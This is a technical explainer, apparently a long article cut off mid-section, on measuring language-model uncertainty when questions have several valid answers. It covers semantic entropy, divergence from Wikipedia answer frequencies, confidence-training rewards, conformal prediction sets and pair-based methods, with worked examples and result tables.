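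Strong disagreement among the ensemble's models requires high entropy in their average prediction. If only one answer is correct, the guarantee for high entropy then applies, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty must be high. Weak disagreement suggests low epistemic uncertainty if the individual models are usually right. Each model then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the disagreement nearly equals the entropy of the average prediction, and the bound for low entropy applies.

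When a question has several valid answers, disagreement between models can be harmless. If one model always outputs "Elsa" and another always outputs "Anna", the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two models, but their average of (0.5, 0.5) is exactly right if both answers are equally common. However much the models disagree, their average is a distribution that could be the true one. Agreement can also mislead, because two models that both output (0.5, 0.5) have a mutual information of 0 even if the question is which sister has ice powers and both are guessing.

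In the first example, disagreement does reveal something about the individual models, since neither matches the true frequencies, although their average does. But each model always gives a valid answer, so it is odd to call either one ignorant.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

To test how much this matters on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to estimate $p^*$ for each one. They took questions from MAQA and AmbigQA and had GPT-4.1-mini reword them to ask for a single answer, such as one essential component of the fire triangle. The same model picked a keyword for each question. A program then searched 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and one of the listed answers.

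A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that Jobs founded the company, so Tomov and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to check whether each passage supported the answer. Each answer's probability in $p^*$ was its share of the supporting passages. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They dropped every question with a listed answer that no passage supported, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The average entropy of $p^*$ was 1.11 on MAQA, about the same as for three equally common answers, and 0.64 on AmbigQA, slightly less than for two.

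They repeated the counts on two large collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, without checking the individual passages. In most cases the estimated distributions were very similar, and so were the final results. They also allowed for error in the counts by treating $p^*$ as uncertain, which made the measures look slightly worse. These checks support using the counts to estimate how often texts state each answer, but they don't show that a good model should give its answers at the same rates.

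### Scores on questions with several answers

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each as a base model and as an instruct model, which is further trained to follow instructions. To estimate $p$, the program drew 30 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. It gave each valid answer missing from the samples a probability of 0.01, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

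Tomov and colleagues scored each measure by its concordance with the divergence. Concordance is the chance that, of two questions, the one the measure ranks as more uncertain also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the scores for semantic entropy and for a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the divergence from the model's activations before the model starts to answer. TriviaQA, which has one correct answer per question, is included for comparison.

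| Model | Entropy, TriviaQA | Entropy, MAQA | Entropy, AmbigQA | Probe, TriviaQA | Probe, MAQA | Probe, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
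| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The score for disagreement among the three base models as a measure of uncertainty fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.51 on MAQA and 0.58 on AmbigQA. Even iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, fell on the Gemma base model from 0.90 on TriviaQA to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.66 on AmbigQA.

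Tomov and colleagues' description of these results as close to random is accurate for semantic entropy on MAQA but too strong for AmbigQA. When they split the AmbigQA questions into those with divergence above log 2 and those below it, semantic entropy on the Gemma base model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 on MAQA and 0.93 on TriviaQA. They attribute the better results on AmbigQA to its many nearly single-answer questions, in which one answer accounts for almost all the counts.

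On MAQA, semantic entropy's score fell as model size increased, from 0.69 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.65 with the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.55 with the 12-billion-parameter version. On TriviaQA, it rose with model size, from 0.78 to 0.85 and 0.91. Small models often have not learned any of the answers to a question and produce a wide range of guesses, so both their entropy and their divergence are high.

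The scores also fell as the entropy of $p^*$ rose. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many measures did worse than guessing, meaning that the model tended to diverge more from $p^*$ when it appeared more certain. This fits the case of two equally common answers, where the more a model favours one of them, the further it is from $p^*$.

### Valid answers in the wrong proportions

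A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is never wrong about the *Frozen* question. Its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is nevertheless

$$0.67 \log\frac{0.67}{0.99} + 0.33 \log\frac{0.33}{0.01} = 0.89$$

This is more than the 0.69 of a model that picks either sister with equal probability when asked which one has ice powers. A model that always outputs "Elsa" also scores 0.89, because the program assigns the missing answer a probability of 0.01. If the program assigned 0.001 instead, the score would be 1.65, even though the model's answers would be the same.

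The divergence is high because it combines two things. Let $v$ be the total probability that the model gives to valid answers, and let $\tilde{p}$ be its distribution over those answers alone, rescaled to total 1. Then

$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log v + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \tilde{p})$$

The first term is 0 if the model always gives a valid answer, and it grows as the model gives wrong answers more often. The second term measures whether the model gives the valid answers in the right proportions. When a question has only one valid answer, the second term is always 0, so the definition causes no trouble on TriviaQA.

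Three models show how differently the two terms can behave. The third names Olaf, the film's snowman, in 40% of its answers.

| Output | Entropy | Divergence | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.63 | 0 | 0% |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Elsa 40%, Anna 20%, Olaf 40% | 1.05 | 0.51 | 40% |

The third model, which gives false answers, has a lower divergence than the second, which nearly always says "Elsa". Entropy correctly ranks the third model as the most likely to make a mistake, but it orders only one of the three pairs correctly by divergence, because the second model has the lowest entropy and the highest divergence. A concordance near 0.5 can therefore arise when entropy detects wrong answers fairly well but is low for models that repeat one valid answer, whose divergence is high.

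Instruct models often behave like the second model. Tomov and colleagues found that these models' entropy fell to 0 on most questions, even where several answers were valid, and that their average divergence was substantially higher than the base models'. As they say, this is a failure to represent the answer distribution, but someone who wants the name of one princess loses nothing if the model always gives the same one.

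Studies that accept any listed answer find a milder loss, and their scores depend only on the first term. The results can be roughly compared by the share of its advantage over guessing that semantic entropy keeps when questions have several answers instead of one. With the Gemma base model, its advantage in concordance fell from 0.41 to 0.05 on MAQA (about 12% kept) and to 0.16 on AmbigQA (about 39%). In the triplet study by Goloburda and colleagues, semantic entropy kept 73% of its prediction rejection ratio. Staliūnaitė and colleagues, using Qwen3 14B, obtained ratios of 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA, so it kept 66%.

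Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies define ignorance, but they also used different models, questions and scores. Scoring the same samples in both ways would show how much of the loss comes from wrong answers and how much from valid answers in unexpected proportions. The probe results need the same check because Tomov and colleagues trained their probes to predict the whole divergence, so a low score doesn't show that the activations lack information about whether an answer is valid.

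### When the proportions matter

Tomov and colleagues give two reasons for their definition. In theory, ideal training on unlimited text would make a model reproduce the frequencies in that text. Any remaining difference between the model's probabilities and those frequencies is therefore epistemic, because more data could remove it. For the same reason, they prefer text frequencies to annotators' judgements, which a model could not have learned from its training data. Empirically, models answer more accurately about facts that occur often in text, and their output probabilities correlate with how often those facts occur.

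The theoretical argument is strongest for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Later training rewards helpful answers, and a model that has learned to give the best-known example first may still know the others. Tomov and colleagues use the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Their method would give metformin a higher probability than the sulfonylureas, a group of diabetes drugs, if more passages describe it as a treatment. But how often texts mention a drug is different from how often it is the right choice, and a doctor who suggests metformin first to every suitable patient is not ignorant of the alternatives.

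Matching the frequencies is clearly the right aim when a question has one outcome that nobody can know for certain. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same divergence to score forecasts in three simulated settings: peer review, loan defaults and audits of AI systems that might be leaking secrets. A program determines each outcome from a set of factors and gives the model a memo that omits some of them. Because the program's rules are known, the exact probability of each outcome given the memo is also known.

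One memo describes a submitted paper with an 86% chance of acceptance. A model that puts the chance at 99% has a divergence of 0.25, which here reflects a real mistake. Of the papers that fit the memo, 14% are rejected, but anyone relying on the forecast would expect only 1%. Acceptance and rejection exclude each other, so probability given to the wrong one makes the forecast worse. But when a question asks for the name of a princess, "Elsa" and "Anna" are both correct.

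Dai and colleagues also object to estimating reference probabilities from a limited number of annotations, because errors in the estimates can hide small differences between models. Wikipedia counts have a similar weakness, but it is unlikely to explain the main results. If the 279 passages about *Frozen* are independent of each other, the estimate of 67% for Elsa has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 67% and 99%. An incomplete answer list could distort the results more, because a valid answer missing from the dataset has a probability of 0 in $p^*$, and a model that gives it is scored as if it had given a wrong answer such as "Olaf".

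Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows. They prove their results for output distributions and ensembles, but support their conclusion about probes only with experiments. They also treat each response as a choice of one answer, so the results do not apply to a model that lists all the answers at once.

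## Scoring whether an answer is acceptable

Someone who asks for one of Jupiter's four large moons needs to know whether an answer such as Ganymede is valid, not how often a model would give it. The probability that an answer is valid can be close to 1 for all four moons at once. Some methods try to estimate this probability, while others take an existing score and choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a set limit.

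### Adding up the probabilities of all the answers

Wang and colleagues, who built the MACE benchmark, propose a score called Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA). As with semantic entropy, the program groups sampled answers by meaning, here 20 of them, and adds up the sequence probabilities in each class $C$ to get $P(C)$. It then adds up all the classes whose total exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

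$$\text{SCA}(x) = \sum_{C:\,P(C) > \tau} P(C)$$

For the headache question, acetaminophen and ibuprofen would both raise the score instead of counting against each other. The method assumes that a model that doesn't know a correct answer will spread its wrong answers over many improbable strings, so the probabilities of the sampled answers will have a small sum.

The class totals should not be normalised. If the program divides them by their sum, or uses each class's share of the samples instead, they add up to 1 on every question. Without a threshold, every question then has the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.50. A threshold helps, but it can stop the score from combining several classes. For normalised probabilities, the best threshold on Llama 3.1 70B was 0.5. At most one class can hold more than half the total, so the score is that class's share, or 0 if there is none.

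| Score, Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC, single-answer questions | AUROC, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| SCA, no threshold | 0.805 | 0.767 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Normalised probabilities, threshold 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.705 |
| Shares of samples, threshold 0.25 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Either normalised version, no threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 |

SCA's AUROC was 0.014 higher than agreement's on the mixture and 0.003 higher on single-answer questions, where the difference was not statistically significant. Across the six Llama and Qwen models, SCA's lead on the mixture ranged from 0.008 to 0.026. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, agreement scored 0.78 and SCA scored 0.76. Wang and colleagues describe SCA's results as state-of-the-art calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration.

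### Two probable wrong answers

SCA's premise fails when a model assigns high probability to two wrong answers. If it gives each of two wrong years for a treaty half the time, those two answers together have all the probability, just as the four moons do when a model reliably names them correctly.

How the program counts repeated samples also matters. The formula adds up all 20 samples, and Wang and colleagues note that class totals can exceed 1, which is possible only if repeats count separately. Among $M$ samples at temperature 1, a string with probability $p(s)$ turns up about $M p(s)$ times and adds $p(s)$ each time. Without a threshold, the expected score is therefore

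$$\mathbb{E}[\text{SCA}] = M \sum_s p(s)^2$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two samples are the same string, so SCA is itself a measure of agreement, but it counts rewordings as disagreement. The table shows expected scores for 20 samples, assuming one wording per answer.

| What the model does | Each distinct string counted once | Every sample counted |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the one correct answer | 1.00 | 20 |
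| Names four valid moons equally often | 1.00 | 5 |
| Gives two wrong years equally often | 1.00 | 10 |
| Guesses evenly among 100 years | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With repeats counted, the model that is always wrong about the treaty scores twice as high as the one that is always right about the moons. This may explain why SCA improves so little on agreement. Counting each string once would remove the penalty for having several valid answers but still give the two wrong years a perfect score. No other weighting can fully solve the problem, because Tomov and colleagues' proof covers every score computed from the output distribution.

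### Asking the model about one answer

Self-judgement instead uses the probability that the model calls a proposed answer true, and the prompt can also list alternative answers. For stated confidence, the model can give its figure with the answer or in a second step. Wang and colleagues tested all of these on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Confidence, one valid answer | Confidence, six | AUROC, single-answer | AUROC, mixture |
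|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | 0.792 | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Self-judgement, alternatives shown | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| Stated in a second step | 0.636 | 0.544 | 0.665 | 0.639 |
| Stated in a second step, alternatives shown | 0.645 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.661 |
| Stated with the answer | 0.948 | 0.923 | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Stated for each of several candidates | 0.819 | 0.569 | 0.607 | 0.484 |

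Self-judgement scores change little as the number of valid answers grows, because the model checks one answer and does not have to choose among them. The exception is the last row, where the model lists several candidates with a confidence for each. Its highest confidence drops sharply when there are more valid answers, and the scores rank answers worse than guessing. The model may be dividing its confidence among the candidates as if only one could be right.

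A method's average confidence can be stable even when it ranks answers poorly. Self-judgement's AUROC fell by 0.06 on the mixture, slightly more than agreement's did. If confidence stays flat while accuracy rises, the same score corresponds to different chances of being right on different questions. A model that has learned a false fact is also likely to confirm it when asked.

Ties are also a problem for stated confidence, because models tend to repeat a few high figures. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones get a confidence of 0.95. Then 64% of the pairs are ties, and even if every other pair is in the right order, the AUROC is only 0.68.

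Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. In the multiple-choice experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting an answer as the model's own instead of the user's raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points for self-judgement, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". Presenting the answer as the user's reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Relabelling the answer is an easy way to improve calibration, but if it lowered all scores by the same amount, their order would not change.

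Some models judge answers better than others. On Qwen2.5 32B, average self-judgement rose from 0.70 to 0.79 as the number of valid answers grew from one to six. Self-judgement also ranked the mixed answers better than both agreement and SCA did, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.74 for SCA.

### Training models to state their confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

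$$R = \ell - (q - \ell)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence and $\ell$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has probability $p$ of being marked correct, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A certainly wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 incurs no penalty but also earns 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be marked correct and reporting that probability as its confidence.

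Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of $2q - q^2$ for correct answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is the same formula written out. On factual questions, training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 0.345 to 0.358. The share of errors they class as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

What such a model learns depends on how the trainer marks its answers. If the trainer compared each answer with one randomly chosen reference answer, the model would learn to express doubt about each of the four moons, even though all four are correct.

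In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how widely a model's sampled answers spread and convert this into an estimated chance of error, using a curve fitted to answers marked correct or incorrect. They then train the model to state that estimate, rather than rewarding it directly for agreeing with correctness labels. On trivia and search questions, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.42 to 0.07, while training with a Brier reward reduced it to 0.16. The Brier version ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82.

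The advantage in calibration was larger on school maths problems (0.03 against 0.33), which neither version had trained on. But the targets come from the spread of the samples, so a model that varies among valid answers would learn to report uncertainty about them. Jenane and colleagues tested the method on datasets that mostly have one answer per question, where this problem would not show.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list $K$ different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is

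$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - \ell_i)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ belongs to the set of valid answers. If a question has only one valid answer, the training requires the confidences to total at most 1. Otherwise they can total more, so a model could list all four moons with a confidence of 1 each.

Qwen3 8B was trained on a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit a patient's symptoms. Its lists of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses and used 510 tokens. Three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence contained an average of 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. However, the first answer in the lists was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

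A sample response in the paper gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. These total 1, as if the diagnoses excluded each other. If only one can be right, these confidences imply that the list is certain to contain it, whereas if each can be right independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7$, or 0.71. One response is weak evidence of how the trained model behaves in general, but it shows that allowing the total to exceed 1 does not by itself make a model treat answers separately.

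### Sets that contain an acceptable answer

Conformal prediction converts any score into a set of answers with a guaranteed success rate. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate $\epsilon$, and the program finds a suitable cut-off using questions whose answers are known. The standard method guarantees that the set contains the reference answer. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, require only one acceptable answer:

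$$P(\text{the set contains at least one acceptable answer}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

A rule called an admission function decides which answers are acceptable. For each known question, the program records the score of the best-scoring acceptable answer. Suppose nine questions give these confidences:

0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.30

For a success rate of 80%, the cut-off is the value in position $(9 + 1) \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.60. The best acceptable answer to a new question is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten questions, so it has at least an 80% chance of reaching the cut-off. If the model's confidence is above 0.60 for Jupiter's moons Io, Europa and Ganymede and 0.40 for Saturn's moon Titan, the set includes the first three and excludes Titan.

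The standard method would instead record the score of one particular reference, which is often lower than the best score. If the eighth-highest of those scores were 0.20, the set would also include Titan.

The guarantee assumes that the known and new questions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when both are drawn at random from the same source. The main theorem also assumes that the admission function accepts only valid answers. The guarantee still holds if the function rejects some valid answers, though the sets may be larger than necessary. If it accepts wrong answers, as a lenient judge might, the guarantee can fail.

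Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a target of 90%. The table shows the average number of candidates per set.

| Task | Standard method | Any acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find an answer in Wikipedia passages | 1,245.7 | 198.0 |
| Find a sentence that settles a claim | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| Find a molecule with given properties | 429.8 | 84.1 |

The reduction is large, although the models are old and 198 candidates would be useless to most people. In the first task, an answer counted wherever its text appeared, so some of the improvement comes from finding the same answer in several passages. The other two tasks are closer to the desert question, because different sentences or molecules can each be an acceptable answer.

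The success rate is an average over all questions, so it can hide failures on one kind of question. Suppose 80% of questions have one valid answer and the set always contains it. The other 20% have many valid answers, each with such a small share of the samples that none reaches the cut-off. Their sets are empty, yet the overall success rate is 80%. Setting a separate cut-off for those questions would help, but that requires a way to identify them.

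### Sampling until the set is good enough

Nobody can score every string that a language model might write. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore build the set by sampling. The program discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and it stops once a score for the whole set is high enough. Calibration chooses the three thresholds, with this guarantee:

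$$P\bigl(P(\text{set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration data}) \ge 1 - \epsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The outer probability allows for an unlucky calibration set. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance of choosing thresholds that fail on more than 20% of new questions. The proof assumes that the questions and their admission functions are independent draws from the same source.

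To test one choice of thresholds, the program counts how many calibration questions end up without an acceptable answer. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of 13 or fewer failures in 100 questions would be 4.7%, and the chance of 14 or fewer would be 8.0%. The choice therefore passes with at most 13 failures. Testing many choices requires a stricter standard, because one might pass by luck.

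A simplified case shows how the number of samples depends on marking. If each sample is acceptable with a known probability $p$, independently of the others, the number needed is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a failure rate of 10%, a model that names the four moons equally often needs nine samples to match one random reference. If the marker accepts any of the moons, one sample is enough.

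Quach and colleagues allowed at most 20 samples per question. If no choice of thresholds passes the test, the method abstains altogether. In experiments on trivia, news summaries and X-ray reports, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. But the trivia experiment counted an answer as acceptable only if it exactly matched a listed answer, so it did not measure how well the method handles valid answers missing from the list.

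*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) returns one response instead of a set. Another language model rates each claim in a response, assuming that the earlier claims are true, and the program multiplies the ratings to score the response. Five claims rated 0.95 each give a score of 0.77. The program then samples only from responses that score above a calibrated threshold, or refuses to answer.

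Earlier conformal methods deleted doubtful claims from a finished response, which could leave it incomplete. Emmenegger and colleagues reported more useful responses on biographies and mathematics problems at the same target error rate. Two biographies with different true content can both pass, because the ratings do not depend on how often the model writes each claim. But refusals count as correct, so a low error rate does not mean the system helps often.

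### Answering or declining

Many systems have to give one answer or none. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, control the error rate among the answers that a system accepts, $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) \le \alpha$. On $n$ calibration questions, a threshold passes if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (E_i - \alpha) + \frac{1-\alpha}{n+1} \le 0$$

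where $E_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. With 99 questions and a target of 15%, a threshold that accepts 50 answers passes if at most six are wrong.

The method picks the loosest threshold that passes along with all stricter candidates, which guards against picking one that passes by chance. But if a very strict candidate fails, the method can't pick any looser one. In this example, a threshold that accepts fewer than six answers fails even if all of them are correct, so the candidates must exclude such thresholds. The guarantee also holds only asymptotically, in the limit of a large calibration set.

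Lin and Dong tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a target error rate of 15% among accepted answers. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages, they used two entropy measures, including semantic entropy. The error rate averaged 14.3%, and the system accepted 46.2% of its answers. A more cautious method based on confidence bounds accepted about six percentage points fewer.

Controlling the error rate does not stop the system from rejecting correct answers when a question has several. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions and uses entropy to decide which to answer:

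| Questions | Entropy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 with one valid answer, which the model mostly knows | Low | 40 |
| 200 with one valid answer, where it mostly guesses | Medium | 120 |
| 400 with several valid answers, all of which it knows | High | 0 |

With a target error rate of 20%, the system could answer every question, since only 16% of all its answers are wrong. But 27% of the answers in the first two groups combined are wrong, so the method stops after the first group, where the error rate is 10%. As a result, the system declines all 400 questions that it would have answered perfectly.

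## Separating ignorance from a choice among correct answers

Tomov and colleagues proved that no formula based on the output distribution alone can always distinguish guessing from choosing among valid answers. Researchers have therefore looked for further information in independent human answers, changes in the model's output when its prompt includes an answer, rewritten questions, and other models.

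### Two coins

Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair. Another coin always lands on the same side, but the forecaster does not know which side. The best forecast for a single toss is 50% heads for either coin. Two tosses of the same coin show the difference:

| Coin | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
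| Always the same side | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Mutual information here measures how much the first toss $Y_1$ helps to predict the second, $Y_2$:

$$I(Y_1;Y_2) = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} p(y_1,y_2)\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

The first toss of the fair coin gives no information about the next one. After one toss of the other coin, we know how the next will land, so the mutual information between the two tosses is log 2.

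The same test works on questions if we replace the tosses with answers from two people who know the subject. Asked to name a desert animal, one zoologist may say a camel and another a scorpion. The first answer doesn't help the model predict the second, so the mutual information is 0. Two historians who know the date of an obscure treaty will give the same year. If the model can only guess evenly among four years, the first historian's answer determines the second's, and the mutual information is log 4, or 1.39.

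Sampling the model twice is not a substitute. Each run starts from the same prompt, so the two answers are independent whether or not the model knows the subject.

### Training on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on questions that each have two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the question, then the second from the question and the first answer. They compare showing the model the first answer to letting a student peek at someone else's exam, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the material.

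After training, nobody has to supply a real answer. The program takes a candidate answer $y$ and computes its probability as the first answer, $p_1(y)$. It then computes the probability that $y$ comes second if $y$ also came first, $p_2(y \mid y)$. The confidence is the ratio

$$C(y) = \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y \mid y)}$$

The ratio for heads is 0.5/0.5 = 1 on the fair coin and 0.5/1 = 0.5 on the other coin. For "camel" it is 0.25/0.25 = 1. For a guessed treaty year it is 0.25/1 = 0.25, the chance that the guess is right.

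The guarantee concerns answers that the experts would never give. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the share of such answers among its responses is at most 1 minus the average of $C$. To see why, consider all the questions that the model cannot tell apart, and let $p^*(y)$ be the true probability of answer $y$, which may vary among them. Two independent experts both answer $y$ with probability $p^*(y)^2$, so

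$$C(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^*(y)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^*(y)^2]} \le P\bigl(p^*(y) > 0\bigr)$$

where the inequality is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound can be loose. If experts answer "Elsa" 90% of the time on half of these questions and 50% of the time on the other half, then $C$ is 0.49/0.53, or 0.92, although "Elsa" is always valid. Uncertainty about proportions therefore still lowers the score, though only slightly here. The guarantee also treats an error as valid if one expert in a hundred makes it.

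The same two probabilities estimate how far the model's probability for an answer is from the true one. The expected squared error is

$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\bigl[p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\bigr]$$

This is 0 for the fair coin. It is 0.25 for the other coin, because the true probability of heads is either 0 or 1 and the forecast of 0.5 is always off by 0.5.

Johnson and colleagues checked these estimates on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. They also made a harder version by adding extra classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. On this version, their best pair-trained network predicted a squared error of 0.153, and the actual error was 0.150. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks predicted 0.014, the same as on the easier version, although its actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. The eight networks had converged on similar mistakes, so the disagreement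 among them did not reflect the increase in error.

One test with text used a small language model trained on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Any true statement about the digit was a valid answer, including its name, its spelling or whether it is even. Asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave the sentence "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5%. When the same sentence had already appeared as a first answer, the probability was 4.8%. The ratio of the first probability to the second, which is the model's confidence, was 0.53, close to the one-in-two chance that an unknown digit is even. Taking the ratio cancels the effect of the model's choice of what to say and how to word it, so the answers don't have to be grouped by meaning.

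Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually at or below the bound. Filtering by this confidence let the model give more answers with fewer errors than filtering by sequence probability or by the size of meaning classes. But the confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and reached about 10,000 on some malformed sentences. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose confidence is far above or below 1.

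### More than two answers per question

Pairs of answers show how much the true probabilities vary, but not the full pattern of variation. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. Doctors might be evenly split on that scan, or they might all agree while the model cannot predict their answer.

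A higher-order predictor outputs a mixture of distributions. If doctors split evenly on whether a scan shows disease, the mixture should put all its weight on a 50% chance that a doctor diagnoses it. If the doctors agree but the model cannot predict their diagnosis, the mixture should put half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. The predictor has higher-order calibration if, among all cases that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the proportions the mixture gives. The uncertainty of an ensemble is usually split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but its members can disagree more or less than the true distributions do. With higher-order calibration, the aleatoric part equals the average entropy of the true distributions over those cases, and the epistemic part equals their average divergence from their mean. The proof needs no assumptions about how the data arise, but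 it guarantees only averages over a group of cases, not the values for any single question.

Since nobody can observe the true distributions directly, Ahdritz and colleagues work with $k$ independent labels per case. If the predictor matches the distribution of such sets perfectly, it departs from full higher-order calibration by at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, 100 labels per case bring this down to 0.1. With ten, it takes 2,500.

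A simpler measure of spread needs only two labels. If $p$ is the probability of heads, the entropy can be replaced with $4p(1-p)$, which is also 0 for a coin that always lands on the same side and reaches its maximum of 1 for a fair coin. Two independent labels differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average of this measure over a group is twice the share of pairs that disagree.

The number of cases needed also grows quickly. With ten possible answers, one of their theorems requires about 8,200 labelled pairs in each group to estimate the distribution of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% probability. With sets of ten labels instead of two, it requires 12.8 million. Fewer may be enough in practice because the theorem covers the worst case, but free-form questions can have thousands of possible answers, even after a program groups different wordings of the same answer.

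On CIFAR-10H, more labels per image made the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty more accurate, with a clear benefit from using more than two. The images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects that people recognised easily, but from odd angles or in tight crops. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty tended to be poor-quality pictures on which people disagreed.

Ahdritz and colleagues suggest getting repeated labels from crowds of annotators or from a large model that teaches a smaller one. The large model can easily supply thousands of answers. But the smaller model then learns how far its predictions are from the large model's, so if it matched them perfectly, it would count as having no ignorance even where the large model is wrong.

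### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

A deployed language model has usually not been trained on pairs, but its prompt can include an answer. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called iterative prompting, which asks the model a question, adds its answer to the prompt and asks again. If the added answer changes the model's next answer, the method treats the change as a sign of ignorance.

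For two rounds, the model's joint distribution is $q(y_1,y_2) = q(y_1 \mid x)\,q(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$. The method assumes that true answers to the same question are independent of each other, as they are for the two zoologists. The divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs then has three parts:

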